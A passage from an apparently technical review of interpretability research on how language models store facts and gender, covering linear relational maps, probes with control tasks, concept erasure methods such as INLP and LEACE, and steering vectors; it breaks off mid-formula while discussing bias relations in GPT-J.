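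Ambiguous names could plausibly explain the poor results with obscure actors and stars. They are a less plausible explanation for the failure with chief executives, because the test included only companies for which GPT-J answered correctly. Rohweder and colleagues give no examples of confused company names.

### How one vector can hold many attributes

Hernandez and colleagues' own explanation, that some answer sets are too large to encode linearly, conflicts with a theorem in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*. The theorem concerns N subjects and R relations, where each relation pairs every subject with a different one of N possible answers. The researchers prove that a one-layer transformer can answer every question correctly if each subject's vector has

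d = 6R log₂ N + 1

numbers. Doubling the number of subjects and answers adds only six numbers per relation.

The proof starts by giving each of the N answers a code, a list of 6 log₂ N random signs, each 1 or −1. With 4,096 answers, a code has 72 signs. The dot product of a code with itself is 72, and the researchers show that the codes can be chosen so that no two different codes have a dot product above 54. Each code therefore matches itself better than it matches any other.

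A subject's vector joins the codes for its answers end to end, with one block per relation. Suppose we shorten each code to two signs, and "trumpet" is (1, −1), "guitar" is (−1, −1), "United States" is (1, 1) and "United Kingdom" is (−1, 1). The vector for Miles Davis is then (1, −1, 1, 1) and the vector for Cat Stevens is (−1, −1, −1, 1). Davis's vector is also the sum of (1, −1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1), so the attributes add without interfering.

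The transformer combines the subject's vector with the number of the requested relation, j. Its MLP then processes each block v, belonging to relation k, as follows:

ReLU(v − 2|j − k|) − ReLU(−v − 2|j − k|)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. If k is the requested relation, the subtracted term is zero and the formula returns v unchanged. For any other relation, the subtracted term is at least 2. Since the entries of v are only 1 or −1, both ReLUs then return zero and the block adds nothing to the sum. The sum over all blocks is therefore the code for the requested answer.

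The network as a whole is non-linear because it has to select a block based on the relation. For a fixed relation, the answer is a linear function of the subject's vector, since a matrix can copy one block and drop the rest. A model can therefore use a non-linear mechanism to answer questions about attributes that it stores linearly.

With this recipe, the 968 fathers would need about 60 of the 4,096 numbers in GPT-J's hidden state, so a large answer set is no obstacle in principle. The number of relations is a tighter limit. With a million possible answers per relation, each relation's block takes about 120 numbers, so the hidden state has room for about 34 relations. A more compact recipe could fit more, but this limit suggests why a model might leave less important attributes out of the subject representation.

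### Trained and frozen embeddings

The theorem shows that a compact linear code is possible, but not that training produces one. To test whether it does, the researchers trained one-layer transformers on random facts about 4,096 subjects, with two to 16 relations. In half of the experiments, training could change the subjects' embeddings (their starting vectors). In the other half, the embeddings stayed frozen at random values, so the network had to learn the facts in its other weights.

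| Test | Trained embeddings | Frozen embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers per vector for perfect recall of 16 relations | 128 | 512 |
| Growth in the required size as subjects increase | logarithmic | proportional to N, or to √N with a wider MLP |
| Linear readout from the subject embedding, on new subjects | near-perfect with enough dimensions | chance |

For the linear readout, the researchers fitted a separate map for each relation on some subjects and tested it on others. Because the facts were random, the kind of subject gave no information about the answer, and chance accuracy was one in 4,096. The maps worked on new subjects because the trained network used the same codes for every subject.

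The frozen networks are the clearest demonstration that a linear map can fail even when the subject's vector doesn't store the attribute non-linearly. With enough dimensions, these networks answered every question correctly, although their subject embeddings contained no information about the facts, which were stored in the weights that process those embeddings. If GPT-J stores facts about chief executives this way, no readout that uses only a company's vector, such as the one for "Microsoft", could work on companies the readout wasn't trained on.

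The researchers also tested the trained networks causally by changing the part of a subject's vector that encodes one attribute. They checked whether the network gave the new answer for that relation and kept its old answers for the others. These edits worked well in all networks with enough dimensions to learn the facts. The MLP in these networks could also retrieve new facts from new subject vectors, but with frozen embeddings the same procedure gave near-chance results.

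Networks with trained and frozen embeddings also make different mistakes. Among networks that had too few dimensions and answered 55% to 59% of questions correctly, 84% of the errors with trained embeddings were right answers to another question about the same subject, compared with 39% with frozen embeddings. Similarly, if a language model's wrong answers about chief executives are often the company's founder or chairman, that would be some evidence that the subject representation contains several attributes and the model selected the wrong one.

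### Probes on five pretrained models

In the same study, the researchers looked for linear codes in five ordinary language models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters (two Qwen models, two Llama models and Phi-4). They used Claude to compile facts about 4,610 people, companies, buildings, films and programming languages, covering 42 relations. For each relation, they trained an affine map on 80% of the subjects and tested it on the rest. The map took the subject representation as input and predicted the unembedding vector of the answer's first token.

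They scored the maps by mean reciprocal rank, which gives 1 if the right token comes first, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third, and so on. The table averages their results over the five models. Layer 0 is the starting vectors, before the model has processed the name.

| Subjects | Number of subjects | Reciprocal rank, layer 0 | Reciprocal rank, best layer | Right token ranked first, best layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
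| People | 866 | 0.44 | 0.69 | 63% |
| Companies | 1,312 | 0.39 | 0.58 | 52% |
| Buildings | 1,662 | 0.37 | 0.56 | 47% |
| Programming languages | 328 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 48% |
| Films | 442 | 0.29 | 0.44 | 38% |

These scores are far above chance (about one in 100,000), and the researchers report that they also exceed the majority baseline. However, probes already reach much of the score at layer 0, presumably because they can guess a person's language or religion from a surname, or learn which answers are common. The rise from 0.44 to 0.69 for people is therefore better evidence of stored knowledge than the final score of 0.69.

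The researchers repeated the test on T-REx, a collection of Wikipedia sentences matched to Wikidata facts, to rule out problems with the data from Claude. They used only facts for which the model ranked the right first token in its top three. In three of the models, the maps ranked the right token first 53% to 55% of the time, compared with 14% to 18% for the majority baseline. Accuracy was about 85% for languages, but for places of birth it was only 30% in the smaller Llama model and 35% in the larger one.

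These results weaken Hernandez and colleagues' inference because they show that more data and a different training method can find linear structure that their methods missed. But they don't show whether the relations that failed are stored linearly. The final dataset doesn't include chief executives, fathers or mothers, although the prompt for compiling the data included each person's father and mother. The closest relation is from companies to their main founder. The score for companies averages this relation with easier ones, such as country and legal structure, so the score could be high even if the maps for founders failed.

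The evidence from pretrained models is also only correlational, as the researchers acknowledge. They ran their interventions and the test with new facts only on the small networks.

Another experiment supports the suspicion that names made of several tokens cause trouble. The researchers trained a small language model on sentences about the same subjects until it had memorised 99.4% of the facts. When each word was one token, so a name could span several tokens, linear maps from the starting vectors ranked the right answer first 71% of the time. In a similar experiment where every name was a single token, they did so over 97% of the time.

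### Relations that need no constant

Grammatical relations are the opposite extreme from the chief executive relation, because their maps hardly need the constant b. In *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models*, Xia and Kalita compared grammatical relations with other kinds, using nearly all of the Bigger Analogy Test Set, which has 40 relations with 50 word pairs each.

| Relations | Model | Matrix and constant | Matrix only |
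|---|---|---|---|
| 14 relations between word forms | GPT-J | 95% | 90% |
| Word meanings and encyclopaedic facts | GPT-J | 61% | 40% |
| Noun to plural, in four languages | Llama-7b | 68% | 56% |
| Thing to colour, in four languages | Llama-7b | 70% | 19% |

The last two rows are averages over German, French, Hungarian and Portuguese. For colours, adding the constant to the subject representation without the matrix was 45% faithful.

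This makes sense because nearly all the information in "walked" comes from "walk", so the matrix mainly has to carry the word over in a new form. A colour, by contrast, comes from a short list, so the constant can raise the scores of all colours, or of the most common one, regardless of the subject.

The colour result also shows how much a finding of "not linear" depends on the method. A researcher who tried only the matrix would get a score of 19% and might conclude that models don't store colours linearly. Adding one constant vector raises the score to 70%, with the same model and the same subject representations.

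### Features that form circles

Some features appear to be non-linear because they don't lie along a single direction. In *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear*, Joshua Engels and colleagues (2024) found that language models represent the days of the week in one circle and the months of the year in another. Moving a day to a different position on the circle changed the models' answers to questions such as which day comes two days after Monday.

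A circle is a problem for the view that each feature is one direction. If Monday is at the far right of the circle, Tuesday and Sunday are equally far on either side, so a scale running from left to right gives them the same value. Telling all seven days apart requires at least two directions.

An affine map can handle days of the week stored on a circle. If each day has its own vector pointing to its place on the circle, the dot product with the hidden state is largest for the right day. Adding two days is a rotation by about 103 degrees, which is a matrix multiplication, just as in Paccanaro and Hinton's arithmetic on ten digits. The operation becomes non-linear only if the number of days also varies, because each number requires a different rotation. A relation template such as "Two days after [s] is" fixes the number, so the map stays linear.

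Later replies made much the same distinction. Chris Olah, a researcher at Anthropic, argued in a July 2024 note that linearity means features combine by addition and vary in strength by scaling, which doesn't require each feature to have only one dimension. Engels and colleagues changed their title to *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*. Their circles are therefore good evidence against a one-dimensional account of weekdays, but don't help explain why a map with thousands of dimensions fails for chief executives.

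### Large sets of answers that a map can read

In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026) tested linear maps on relations with hundreds of possible answers. They used hierarchies from five domains (locations, people, organisations, organisms and research topics). In the location hierarchy, for example, Tokyo is part of Japan, which is part of Eastern Asia. They estimated an affine map from each item to the category above it, then inverted the map to get a direction for every category, as Chanin and colleagues do.

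The researchers tested the map on branches of the hierarchy they had not used to estimate it. For locations, they estimated it from Europe, the Americas and Oceania and tested it on Asia and Africa. Across four Llama and Qwen models, the right category scored highest 53% to 98% of the time, depending on the model and domain. When they shuffled the category labels in the test set, accuracy fell below 2%, so the maps must capture links between particular items and their categories.

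This is further evidence that a long list of answers doesn't prevent linear decoding. But thousands of places in the hierarchies share a few hundred parent categories, whereas nearly every company has its own chief executive. Sakata and colleagues also chose from a list of categories, which avoided the first-token problem.

Successful decoding didn't guarantee successful edits. In Qwen3-14B, the maps identified the right category for 80% of organisms, but edits along the same directions made the new category more likely than the old one in only 12% of cases. In Llama-3.1-8B, the maps were right for 75% of organisms and the edits worked in 53% of cases, while random directions of the same length almost never worked. Replacing the separate maps for the five domains with a single map lowered accuracy from 75% to 66%, but lowered the success rate of edits more, from 56% to 36%. Sakata and colleagues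 caution that their results don't imply a wholly linear mechanism.

The relation itself can also be read linearly. Popovič and Färber (2026), in *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, trained probes to identify which of five relations, such as parent to child, a sentence expresses, just before the model names the second person or thing. With five training examples per relation, probes on the outputs of individual attention heads were correct about 91% of the time in Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 20% for guessing. Accuracy was 65% when the probes used only what the heads took from the last token of the first person or thing's name.

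These probes identify the question, not its answer, so they can't show whether a father's name is stored linearly. But they make it less likely that maps for parents fail because the model lacks a clear representation of the relation in question. They also show that information from outside the subject's last token matters during recall, and an affine map on the subject representation omits it.

### An experiment that could decide

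Researchers would have to test the failing relations with enough data to decide between the explanations. The 90 or so companies that GPT-J gets right are too few to train a map with 4,096 inputs. A better test would be to train a model on made-up facts about tens of thousands of invented companies, each with a randomly chosen chief executive. Every name should be a single token, and each executive should run several companies, so that the answers for companies not used to train the readout still appear in its training data.

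The researchers would then train two readouts on the same subject representations, one linear and one a small non-linear network, and test both on companies left out of training. Because the facts would be random, neither readout could infer an answer from the company's name.

- If the linear readout works, the earlier failures could well have come from the estimation method or the data.
- If only the non-linear network works, the model stores the answer non-linearly in the subject representation.
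- If neither works although the model answers correctly, the likeliest explanation is that the model looks the answer up in later layers.

A comparison on real companies would still be necessary, because a model may store random facts differently from facts that appear in thousands of training documents. If Merullo and colleagues are right about training frequency, the linear readout should also improve as each invented fact appears more often in training.

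## Whether the model uses the attribute that can be decoded

A successful linear readout does not show that the model uses the attribute being decoded. In the four-name example near the start, a probe separates the women from the men perfectly using the first number of the hidden state, while the model uses only the second. In a real model, nobody knows in advance which parts of a hidden state the later layers use. Gender could be almost perfectly decodable at some layer and have no effect on the model's output.

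### What a probe can learn by itself

A probe is a trained model, so some of its accuracy can come from its own training. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much. They trained probes on ELMo, a language model from 2018, to label each word in a sentence with one of 45 parts of speech. They also trained probes on a control task, which gave every word in the vocabulary a random label, so "dog" might count as an adverb wherever it appears. ELMo can't have learned these labels, so the probe has to memorise them word by word. They defined selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

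| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Linear, weight matrix limited to rank 10 | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| Network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Network with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large network is 0.1 points better than the linear probe on the real task, but it is also far better at memorising random labels, so its small advantage is not evidence that ELMo stores parts of speech non-linearly. Comparing layers by accuracy can mislead in the same way. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer just makes it easier to identify the word.

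*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks don't resemble language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but it has only one label in the control task, so the best possible probe only memorises each word's label.

Memorising only helps a probe if the same words appear in the training and test data. An and colleagues tested their probes on names that weren't in the training set, so a probe trained on random labels would have done no better than the majority baseline. The greater risk with names is that a probe picks up a shared property such as spelling instead of gender, since many women's names end in "a".

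*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses a control that could help identify probes that detect only a correlated feature. Its probes predict which hidden states from a chain of reasoning lead to the right answer when researchers insert them into another run. States from earlier in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. To control for this, the researchers shuffled the labels among states at the same position. The real probes beat this control by an average of 0.284 AUC in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B. For gender, researchers could shuffle the labels among names with the same last letter, and a probe that detects only the last letter would do equally well on real and shuffled labels.

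### Removing gender one direction at a time

Even a selective probe can't show that a model uses the attribute. A more direct test is to remove the attribute and see what changes. Gonen and Goldberg had shown that gender remains readable after the removal of a single direction, so Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, repeat the removal. Their method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), has three steps:

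1. Train a linear classifier to predict gender from the vectors, and call its weights w.
2. Subtract each vector's component along w, so that x becomes x − (x · w / w · w) w.
3. Train a new classifier on the results and go back to step 2, until no classifier beats the majority baseline.

After step 2, w · x is zero for every vector, so the old classifier gives them all the same score. The next classifier has to use a direction at right angles to w.

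In the four-name example, suppose the first classifier uses only the first number. Removing that number changes none of the model's answers. The second numbers are 3 for Maria, 0 for Ingrid, −2 for John and −1 for Omar, so a new classifier can still separate the women from the men with a cut-off of −0.5. INLP then removes the second number, which is the one the model uses. Both numbers are now gone, so the model answers "he" for everyone, including Maria.

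Ravfogel and colleagues first applied INLP to GloVe word vectors, using the 7,500 most male-leaning words, the 7,500 most female-leaning words and 7,500 neutral ones. After 35 rounds, a linear classifier's accuracy at telling male-leaning from female-leaning words had fallen from 100% to 49.3%, but a small non-linear network still reached 85.0%. Learning the directions from data worked much better than choosing them by hand. Ten rounds of INLP reduced linear accuracy to 54.4%, while removing ten directions based on the word pairs of Bolukbasi and colleagues reduced it only to 80.7%.

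The second test used 393,423 online biographies of people in 28 occupations. The researchers removed gender from three kinds of text representation and trained a linear classifier to predict the occupation. For each occupation, they calculated the difference between the shares of women and men whose occupation the classifier predicted correctly. The gender gap in the table is the root mean square of these 28 differences.

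| Representation | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Gender gap before | Gender gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 78.2% | 80.1% | 0.203 | 0.124 |
| FastText word vectors | 78.1% | 73.0% | 0.184 | 0.089 |
| BERT, a language model from 2018 | 80.9% | 75.2% | 0.184 | 0.095 |

With BERT, the gap initially favoured women most in occupations where most people are women. The correlation between the gap and the share of women fell from 0.883 to 0.470. The occupation classifier had evidently relied on gender or on something closely tied to it.

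But this result is about the classifier the researchers trained, and BERT only supplied its input. It also doesn't explain the 5.7-point loss of accuracy with BERT. The researchers used 300 gender classifiers in that test, and removing so many directions could lower accuracy even if they were unrelated to gender.

### Amnesic probing

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) dealt with both problems. They removed grammatical and other properties from BERT's final hidden states and measured how well BERT itself still predicted words. For comparison, they removed the same number of random directions.

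| Property removed | Directions removed | Probe accuracy (majority baseline) | Word prediction, intact | Word prediction, random removal | Word prediction, property removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 264 | 92% (32%) | 94.1% | 89.7% | 61.9% |
| Type of named entity | 133 | 94% (86%) | 94.0% | 92.6% | 83.1% |
| Grammatical dependency | 738 | 76% (11%) | 94.1% | 12.3% | 7.1% |
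| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85% (59%) | 94.0% | 93.8% | 94.2% |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 83% (59%) | 94.0% | 93.9% | 94.3% |

BERT's predictions depend heavily on parts of speech. A probe can also find phrase boundaries easily, but removing that information did not harm the predictions. Across the six properties tested, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage from removal (0.085). Six properties is a small sample for a correlation, so the result for phrase boundaries is more convincing evidence that a model may not use an attribute a probe can decode.

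The test is nearly useless for dependencies because INLP removed 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and removing that many at random also ruins the predictions.

In these tests, BERT could see the word it had to predict, which is why it was right 94% of the time. When the researchers hid the word, BERT was right 57.7% of the time before anything was removed. Removing information about where phrases end then lowered its accuracy by 1.5 points, compared with 0.4 for removing random directions. So a model can ignore an attribute in one task and use it in another. None of the six properties was gender, but a model might likewise use the gender of a name to choose a pronoun and ignore it when guessing an occupation.

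### Erasing an attribute in one step

INLP removes more than it needs to. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) removed only the direction between the averages of the two groups. This hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP, and it changed the rest of the space less. Ravfogel and colleagues had taken the many rounds as a sign that gender occupies dozens to hundreds of directions. The result undermines that conclusion, since the number of rounds probably depends more on the algorithm than on how gender is represented.

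*LEACE* (2023) gives a formula that provably hides an attribute from every linear classifier:

x_new = x − Σ^(1/2) P Σ^(−1/2) (x − μ)

Here μ is the average of all the vectors and Σ is their covariance matrix. The formula subtracts μ from x, then multiplies by Σ^(−1/2), which rescales the space so that the vectors vary equally in every direction. P keeps only the component along the line between the two groups' averages, and Σ^(1/2) undoes the rescaling. Subtracting the result from x leaves both groups with the same average. According to *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026), no other affine map that does this changes the vectors less, measured by average squared distance.

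If women and men have the same average vector, any linear score also has the same average for both groups. Logistic regression, like most training methods, minimises a convex loss, and replacing everyone's score with their group's average can't increase such a loss. Since the two averages are equal, a linear classifier that uses the vectors can't achieve a lower loss than one that gives everyone the same score.

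The guarantee covers the loss, but not how well a score ranks people. Suppose three women have scores of 1, 1 and −2, and three men all have 0. Both groups average zero, yet the woman scores higher in six of the nine possible woman-man pairs, which gives an AUC of 0.67. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* points out that equal averages don't guarantee an AUC of 0.5, the level of chance.

A more serious limit for language models is that their later layers are non-linear. If erasing gender at a middle layer changes nothing, the later layers may have recovered it from what remains, as the small network did with the GloVe vectors, or copied it from another position in the text.

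### Gender directions in GPT-J

Fabien Roger, writing on the Alignment Forum, compared several ways of finding a gender direction in GPT-J. Instead of removing the direction, Roger swapped the component along it between two sentences. Take "but her favorite color is" and "but his favorite color is". If d is a direction of length 1, the new hidden state is

h_new = h_his + [ (h_her − h_his) · d ] d

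This keeps everything from the "his" sentence except the component along d, which comes from the "her" sentence. If only the difference along d affects GPT-J's answer, the model should now answer "pink", as it does for "her", instead of "blue".

| Way of finding the direction | Result of the swap |
|---|---|
| Train a classifier on sentences about women and men | Fails, although the classifier labels sentences almost perfectly |
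| Subtract the unembedding of "he" from that of "she" | Fails in the middle layers, works at the last layer on simple tests |
| Take the small change that most favours "she" over "he" | Fails |
| RLACE: find the direction whose removal best stops linear classifiers | Works fairly well, and to some extent on French sentences |
| Search directly for the direction that makes swaps succeed | Works slightly better, including in French |

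A perfect classifier can give a poor direction because, if one flat boundary separates the two groups, many others usually do too. The few sentences near the boundary largely determine which boundary training produces. The direction may be largely unrelated to how GPT-J distinguishes "he" from "she".

The last method had an advantage because Roger optimised it for the same kind of swap used in the test. The French sentences are better evidence because the training sentences were all English. In a later note, Roger reported being less excited about the method because it worked much less well on ordinary web text with swapped names and pronouns, where methods based on the difference between group averages still worked reasonably well. Removing the gender direction also failed to reduce bias consistently on standard benchmarks, so a direction can control pronouns without being the source of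 a model's stereotypes.

### Why the best probe makes a poor edit

A good probe has to cancel out variation in other attributes. Suppose the first number in a hidden state is gender plus topic, with gender equal to 1 for women and −1 for men, and the second number is topic alone. A probe with weights (1, −1) subtracts the topic and reads gender exactly. If topic doesn't depend on gender, women and men differ on average only in the first number, so the edit that turns a man's representation into a woman's lies along (1, 0). An edit along (1, −1) would also change the topic.

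Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested whether this happens in language models. They compared a whole range of directions,

w = (C + λI)⁻¹ (μ₁ − μ₀)

where μ₁ and μ₀ are the averages of the two groups and C is the covariance within the groups. With a small λ, w is close to the best linear probe. With a large λ, it approaches the difference between the averages. Stronger edits have larger effects of every kind, so the researchers scaled each edit to cause the same amount of change in the model's predictions on neutral sentences.

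Researchers tested truthfulness and sentiment in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the directions that worked best for steering, which means adding the direction to the hidden state, were closer to the difference between averages than those that worked best for probing. The exact best direction for steering was harder to identify. For sentiment, an intermediate direction had a 27% to 56% stronger effect than the difference between averages, but this advantage shrank or disappeared when the researchers used matching texts for probing and steering.

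They didn't test gender, and they computed their directions with a formula rather than by training probes. Still, Roger's results with gender fit the same pattern. Park and colleagues had also found that the vector that measures gender at the final layer generally differs from the one that changes it.

### Successful edits with an inaccurate map

If reading and editing need different directions, an affine map that is bad at one could be good at the other. This could help explain why, in GPT-J, edits based on the maps of Hernandez and colleagues succeeded 81% of the time, although the maps' outputs matched the model's answers only 59% of the time.

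An edit is an easier test for three reasons. The researchers supply the target themselves by running the model on a real guitarist. The edit doesn't use the constant b, so it is unaffected by a bad constant, which can make the map output "trumpet" for everyone. After the edit, the model's own later layers compute the answer, using the non-linear steps that the map only approximates.

In the earlier toy model of trumpeters and guitarists, the unboosted map gives the wrong answer for the guitarist at s = −0.4. An edit based on the same map still turns that guitarist into a trumpeter, and any slope between 0 and about 1.96 would do the same.

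For an edit to succeed, therefore, the map must find a direction that the later layers respond to, but it need not predict the model's answers. A successful edit is evidence of use only in that limited sense. An oversized edit may also push the representation far beyond where any real musician lies, and the model's behaviour there may be a poor guide to how it handles real names. Roger's swaps are better in this respect because the size of the change comes from a real sentence.

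### The same feature for pronouns and occupations

Dunefsky and Cohan (2024), in *Observable Propagation*, look for evidence of use in the model's weights. They start with an output, such as the score for "she" minus the score for "he", and work backwards to find what the earlier layers read to produce it. If a layer computes Wx and the output is n · (Wx), then

n · (Wx) = (Wᵀn) · x

so Wᵀn is the direction that this layer reads. An affine map for gender reduces to a single direction in the same way. In attention layers, the method holds fixed how much each position attends to the others and follows only what they pass on. For non-linear steps, it uses the derivative at one point. It needs almost no data and no labels.

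They applied this to GPT-Neo-1.3B, a 24-layer model from 2021. They compared its predictions of "she" and "he" after a person's name, and its predictions of stereotyped occupations (nurse, teacher and secretary against programmer, engineer and doctor) after prompts such as "My friend [name] is an excellent". They traced both outputs back to the name through some of the same attention heads. The directions for the two outputs were almost parallel, with cosine similarities of 0.966 and 0.977 along two routes, where 1 means the directions are identical.

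On 600 artificial prompts, a name's position along the occupation direction explained 88% of the variance in the model's preference between the two sets of occupations. In a million tokens of ordinary text, the tokens furthest along the direction were mostly women's names, such as "Rita" and "Catherine". Words such as "husband", "brother" and "his" were at the other end.

This is some of the most direct evidence that a model uses gender to predict occupations, because the direction comes from the model's own weights. It also explains why removing bias is hard. If GPT-Neo uses one feature both to predict occupations and to choose pronouns, deleting that feature would also make the model worse at choosing the right pronoun for Jane.

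The similarity may be partly an effect of the method. The method traces both directions back through the same heads, and a head that transmits only a few kinds of information would make many different outputs look alike. Tracing an unrelated output, such as political party, through the same heads would show how much this matters. The method also ignores how the model decides where to attend. The head with the largest direction for "she" against "he" had little effect when the researchers intervened on it, and they suspect attention is the reason.

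### A name that decodes without changing the output

Van Koevering and Field (2026), in *It's How You Ask*, report the opposite result for the name at the end of a letter. They had GPT-4 rewrite each of 427 real requests for emails, job applications and resignation letters in a style more common among women, with more hedges and tag questions, or in a style more common among men. They then added "Sign off as" and one of the most common male or female names in the 1990 US census.

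The name's gender had no significant effect on the response's length, readability or any of the four other measures of complexity. The request's writing style affected several of these measures. Linear probes on Llama-3.2-3B identified the style with 98.8% accuracy and the gender of the name with up to 71.7%, compared with about 50% for guessing. Van Koevering and Field conclude that the network encodes explicit gender cues "but does not route them to influence generation".

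The evidence doesn't support a claim about routing. According to a footnote, all results come from GPT-4 unless otherwise stated, and the paper mentions no other model for the sign-off responses, so the responses and the probes probably come from different models. The researchers also never edited the name's gender inside Llama. They did replace hidden states from one writing style with those from the other, which changed Llama's predictions a great deal, but this only tests the effect of writing style.

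The probe result is also hard to interpret. With so few names, the same ones almost certainly appear in both the training and test data, so the probe could have memorised them. Hewitt and Liang designed control tasks for this situation. Giving each name a random gender would show how much of the 71.7% score comes from memorising. The score is also surprisingly low for a prompt that contains the name. The researchers averaged the hidden states over the whole prompt, which may have diluted the information.

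The experiment shows that a sign-off name makes little difference to the complexity of a letter, but the name may still affect other outputs. An and colleagues found that changing a name in a biography can change which occupation a model gives, and a readability measure would not detect such an effect.

### Steering that works both ways, or only sometimes

In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Gender Sensitivity in Dense Retrieval Models*, Chen, de Rijke and Eickhoff (2026) found an edit that seems to work for the wrong reason. They studied five small models that score how well a document matches a search query. Each document had a male, a female and a neutral version, which should all get the same score for a query such as "how to become CEO". The steering vector was the average difference in activations between two versions.

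The difference in score between the male and female versions shrank both when the researchers added the vector to the input embeddings and when they subtracted it. Adding and subtracting a gender direction should have opposite effects, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the edit may simply add noise. At a few attention heads in later layers, adding the vector favoured the female versions and subtracting it favoured the male ones, as expected.

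Those heads also match words in the query with words in the document. For the query "when is a partner too tall?", a neutral document containing "partner" has an advantage unrelated to gender. Disabling the heads reduced the average gaps between versions but not the largest gaps between neutral and gendered ones, which came from such word matches. Editing these heads could therefore change how the model judges relevance as well as how it treats gender.

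Steering vectors also vary in how well they work from one example to the next. In the master's thesis *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), Braun tested them in Llama 2-7B-Chat on 36 datasets about an assistant's behaviour and personality. Each vector was the average difference between activations with and without the behaviour. Steering was more reliable when the differences for individual examples pointed in similar directions, and when examples with and without the behaviour were well separated along the vector. Braun concludes that steering fails when no single direction captures the model's representation of a behaviour well. A dataset that mixes several distinct behaviours could produce the same pattern.

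Braun also built vectors from seven types of prompt. They pointed in clearly different directions but worked about equally well overall, so the fact that one vector works doesn't show that it is the model's only direction for that behaviour. Roger found some evidence of a single best direction for gender. At one layer of GPT-J, directions worked better the closer they were to the one found by the direct search.

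### The claims each test supports

"The model uses gender" can mean that a task depends on gender, that the output changes with it, or that a particular direction carries it. Different tests support different versions of this claim.

| Result | Claim it supports | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| A probe works on new subjects | A linear readout can recover something that goes with the attribute | Whether later layers read it |
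| Removing the attribute does more harm than removing random directions | The task depends on something in those directions | Whether that is the attribute or something correlated with it |
| Removing the attribute changes nothing | The task doesn't need the linear information at that layer and position | Whether the model uses non-linear traces or copies elsewhere |
| Adding a direction changes the answer, and subtracting it has the opposite effect | Later layers respond to the direction | Whether they rely on it for ordinary text |
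| Swapping one component between matched sentences also swaps the answers | The direction carries a difference that the model acts on | Whether it carries anything else |
| Changing a name in the prompt changes the output | The model responds to the name | Whether gender is the reason |

If removing gender information leaves a model's job recommendations unchanged, researchers should show that the same removal stops the model from choosing "she" for Maria before they conclude that it ignores gender when recommending jobs. If the model still chooses "she", the removal has missed gender information that the model can use, and its job recommendations may still depend on that information.

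## How much the tests on gender and other social attributes can show

The affine map from occupations to gender has some of the highest scores in the dataset of Hernandez and colleagues. In GPT-J, it matched the model's answer 98% of the time, and every edit based on it worked. But the relation has only 19 occupations, and each test used about ten of them.

### The seven relations

Hernandez and colleagues wrote seven relations to capture implicit biases, such as the link between "doctor" and "man". They built the map for each relation from eight example subjects. The test uses only the other subjects for which GPT-J gives the listed answer, and the "tested" column shows their average number. The best layer is the one where edits worked best.

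| Relation | Possible answers | Examples | Tested | Best layer | Faithfulness | Causality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation to gender | 2 | 19 | 9.6 | 4 | 98% ± 4 | 100% |
| Name to gender | 2 | 19 | 11.0 | input embedding | 80% ± 16 | 94% |
| Characteristic to gender | 2 | 30 | 15.9 | 1 | 77% ± 11 | 97% |
| University degree to gender | 2 | 38 | – | – | – | – |
| Name to religion | 5 | 31 | 17.0 | 4 | 80% ± 10 | 99% |
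| Name to birthplace | 8 | 31 | 17.1 | 7 | 92% ± 5 | 96% |
| Occupation to age | 2 | 45 | 25.7 | 5 | 68% ± 3 | 100% |

University degrees have no score because GPT-J gave too few of the listed answers. The researchers skip a relation when a model gets fewer than eight of the remaining subjects right, and the other six relations account for all 96 bias examples that GPT-J answered correctly. GPT-J therefore got fewer than eight of 30 degrees right, while choosing randomly between "man" and "woman" would get about 15. The older GPT-2-XL averaged 21.5 correct answers and LLaMA-13B averaged 24.2. GPT-J may have answered with a word other than "man" or "woman", in which case a different prompt might have fixed the problem.

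This makes a result from *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models* look odd. A GPT-J map for the same relation gave the listed answer about 65% of the time. If the prompts were similar, the map did far better than the model it is supposed to approximate, which is possible only because the study scores maps against the dataset's answers rather than GPT-J's. In that case, the 65% is probably not a good description of GPT-J.

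The occupation score has a different limitation. The test drops occupations where GPT-J does not follow the listed stereotype, so the 98% covers only those where GPT-J matches the list. A map that had learned the common stereotypes, but not where GPT-J differs from them, would score no lower for it.

Birthplace is the most convincing of the seven relations. It has eight possible answers, and the most common one could cover as few as four of the 31 names, so a map that ignored the name might score very badly. Religion has five possible answers, so it is also harder to get right without using the name. But the two relations may overlap, because a map that only detected which part of the world a name comes from could do well on both. Names such as Boutros, an Arabic form of Peter common among Egyptian Christians, would help to separate them.

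### Nine names out of eleven

The map for names matched GPT-J on 80% of 11 names, or about nine. If these were a random sample, the Wilson formula would give a 95% confidence interval for the share of names in general that the map would match:

[ p + z²/2n ± z √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / (1 + z²/n)

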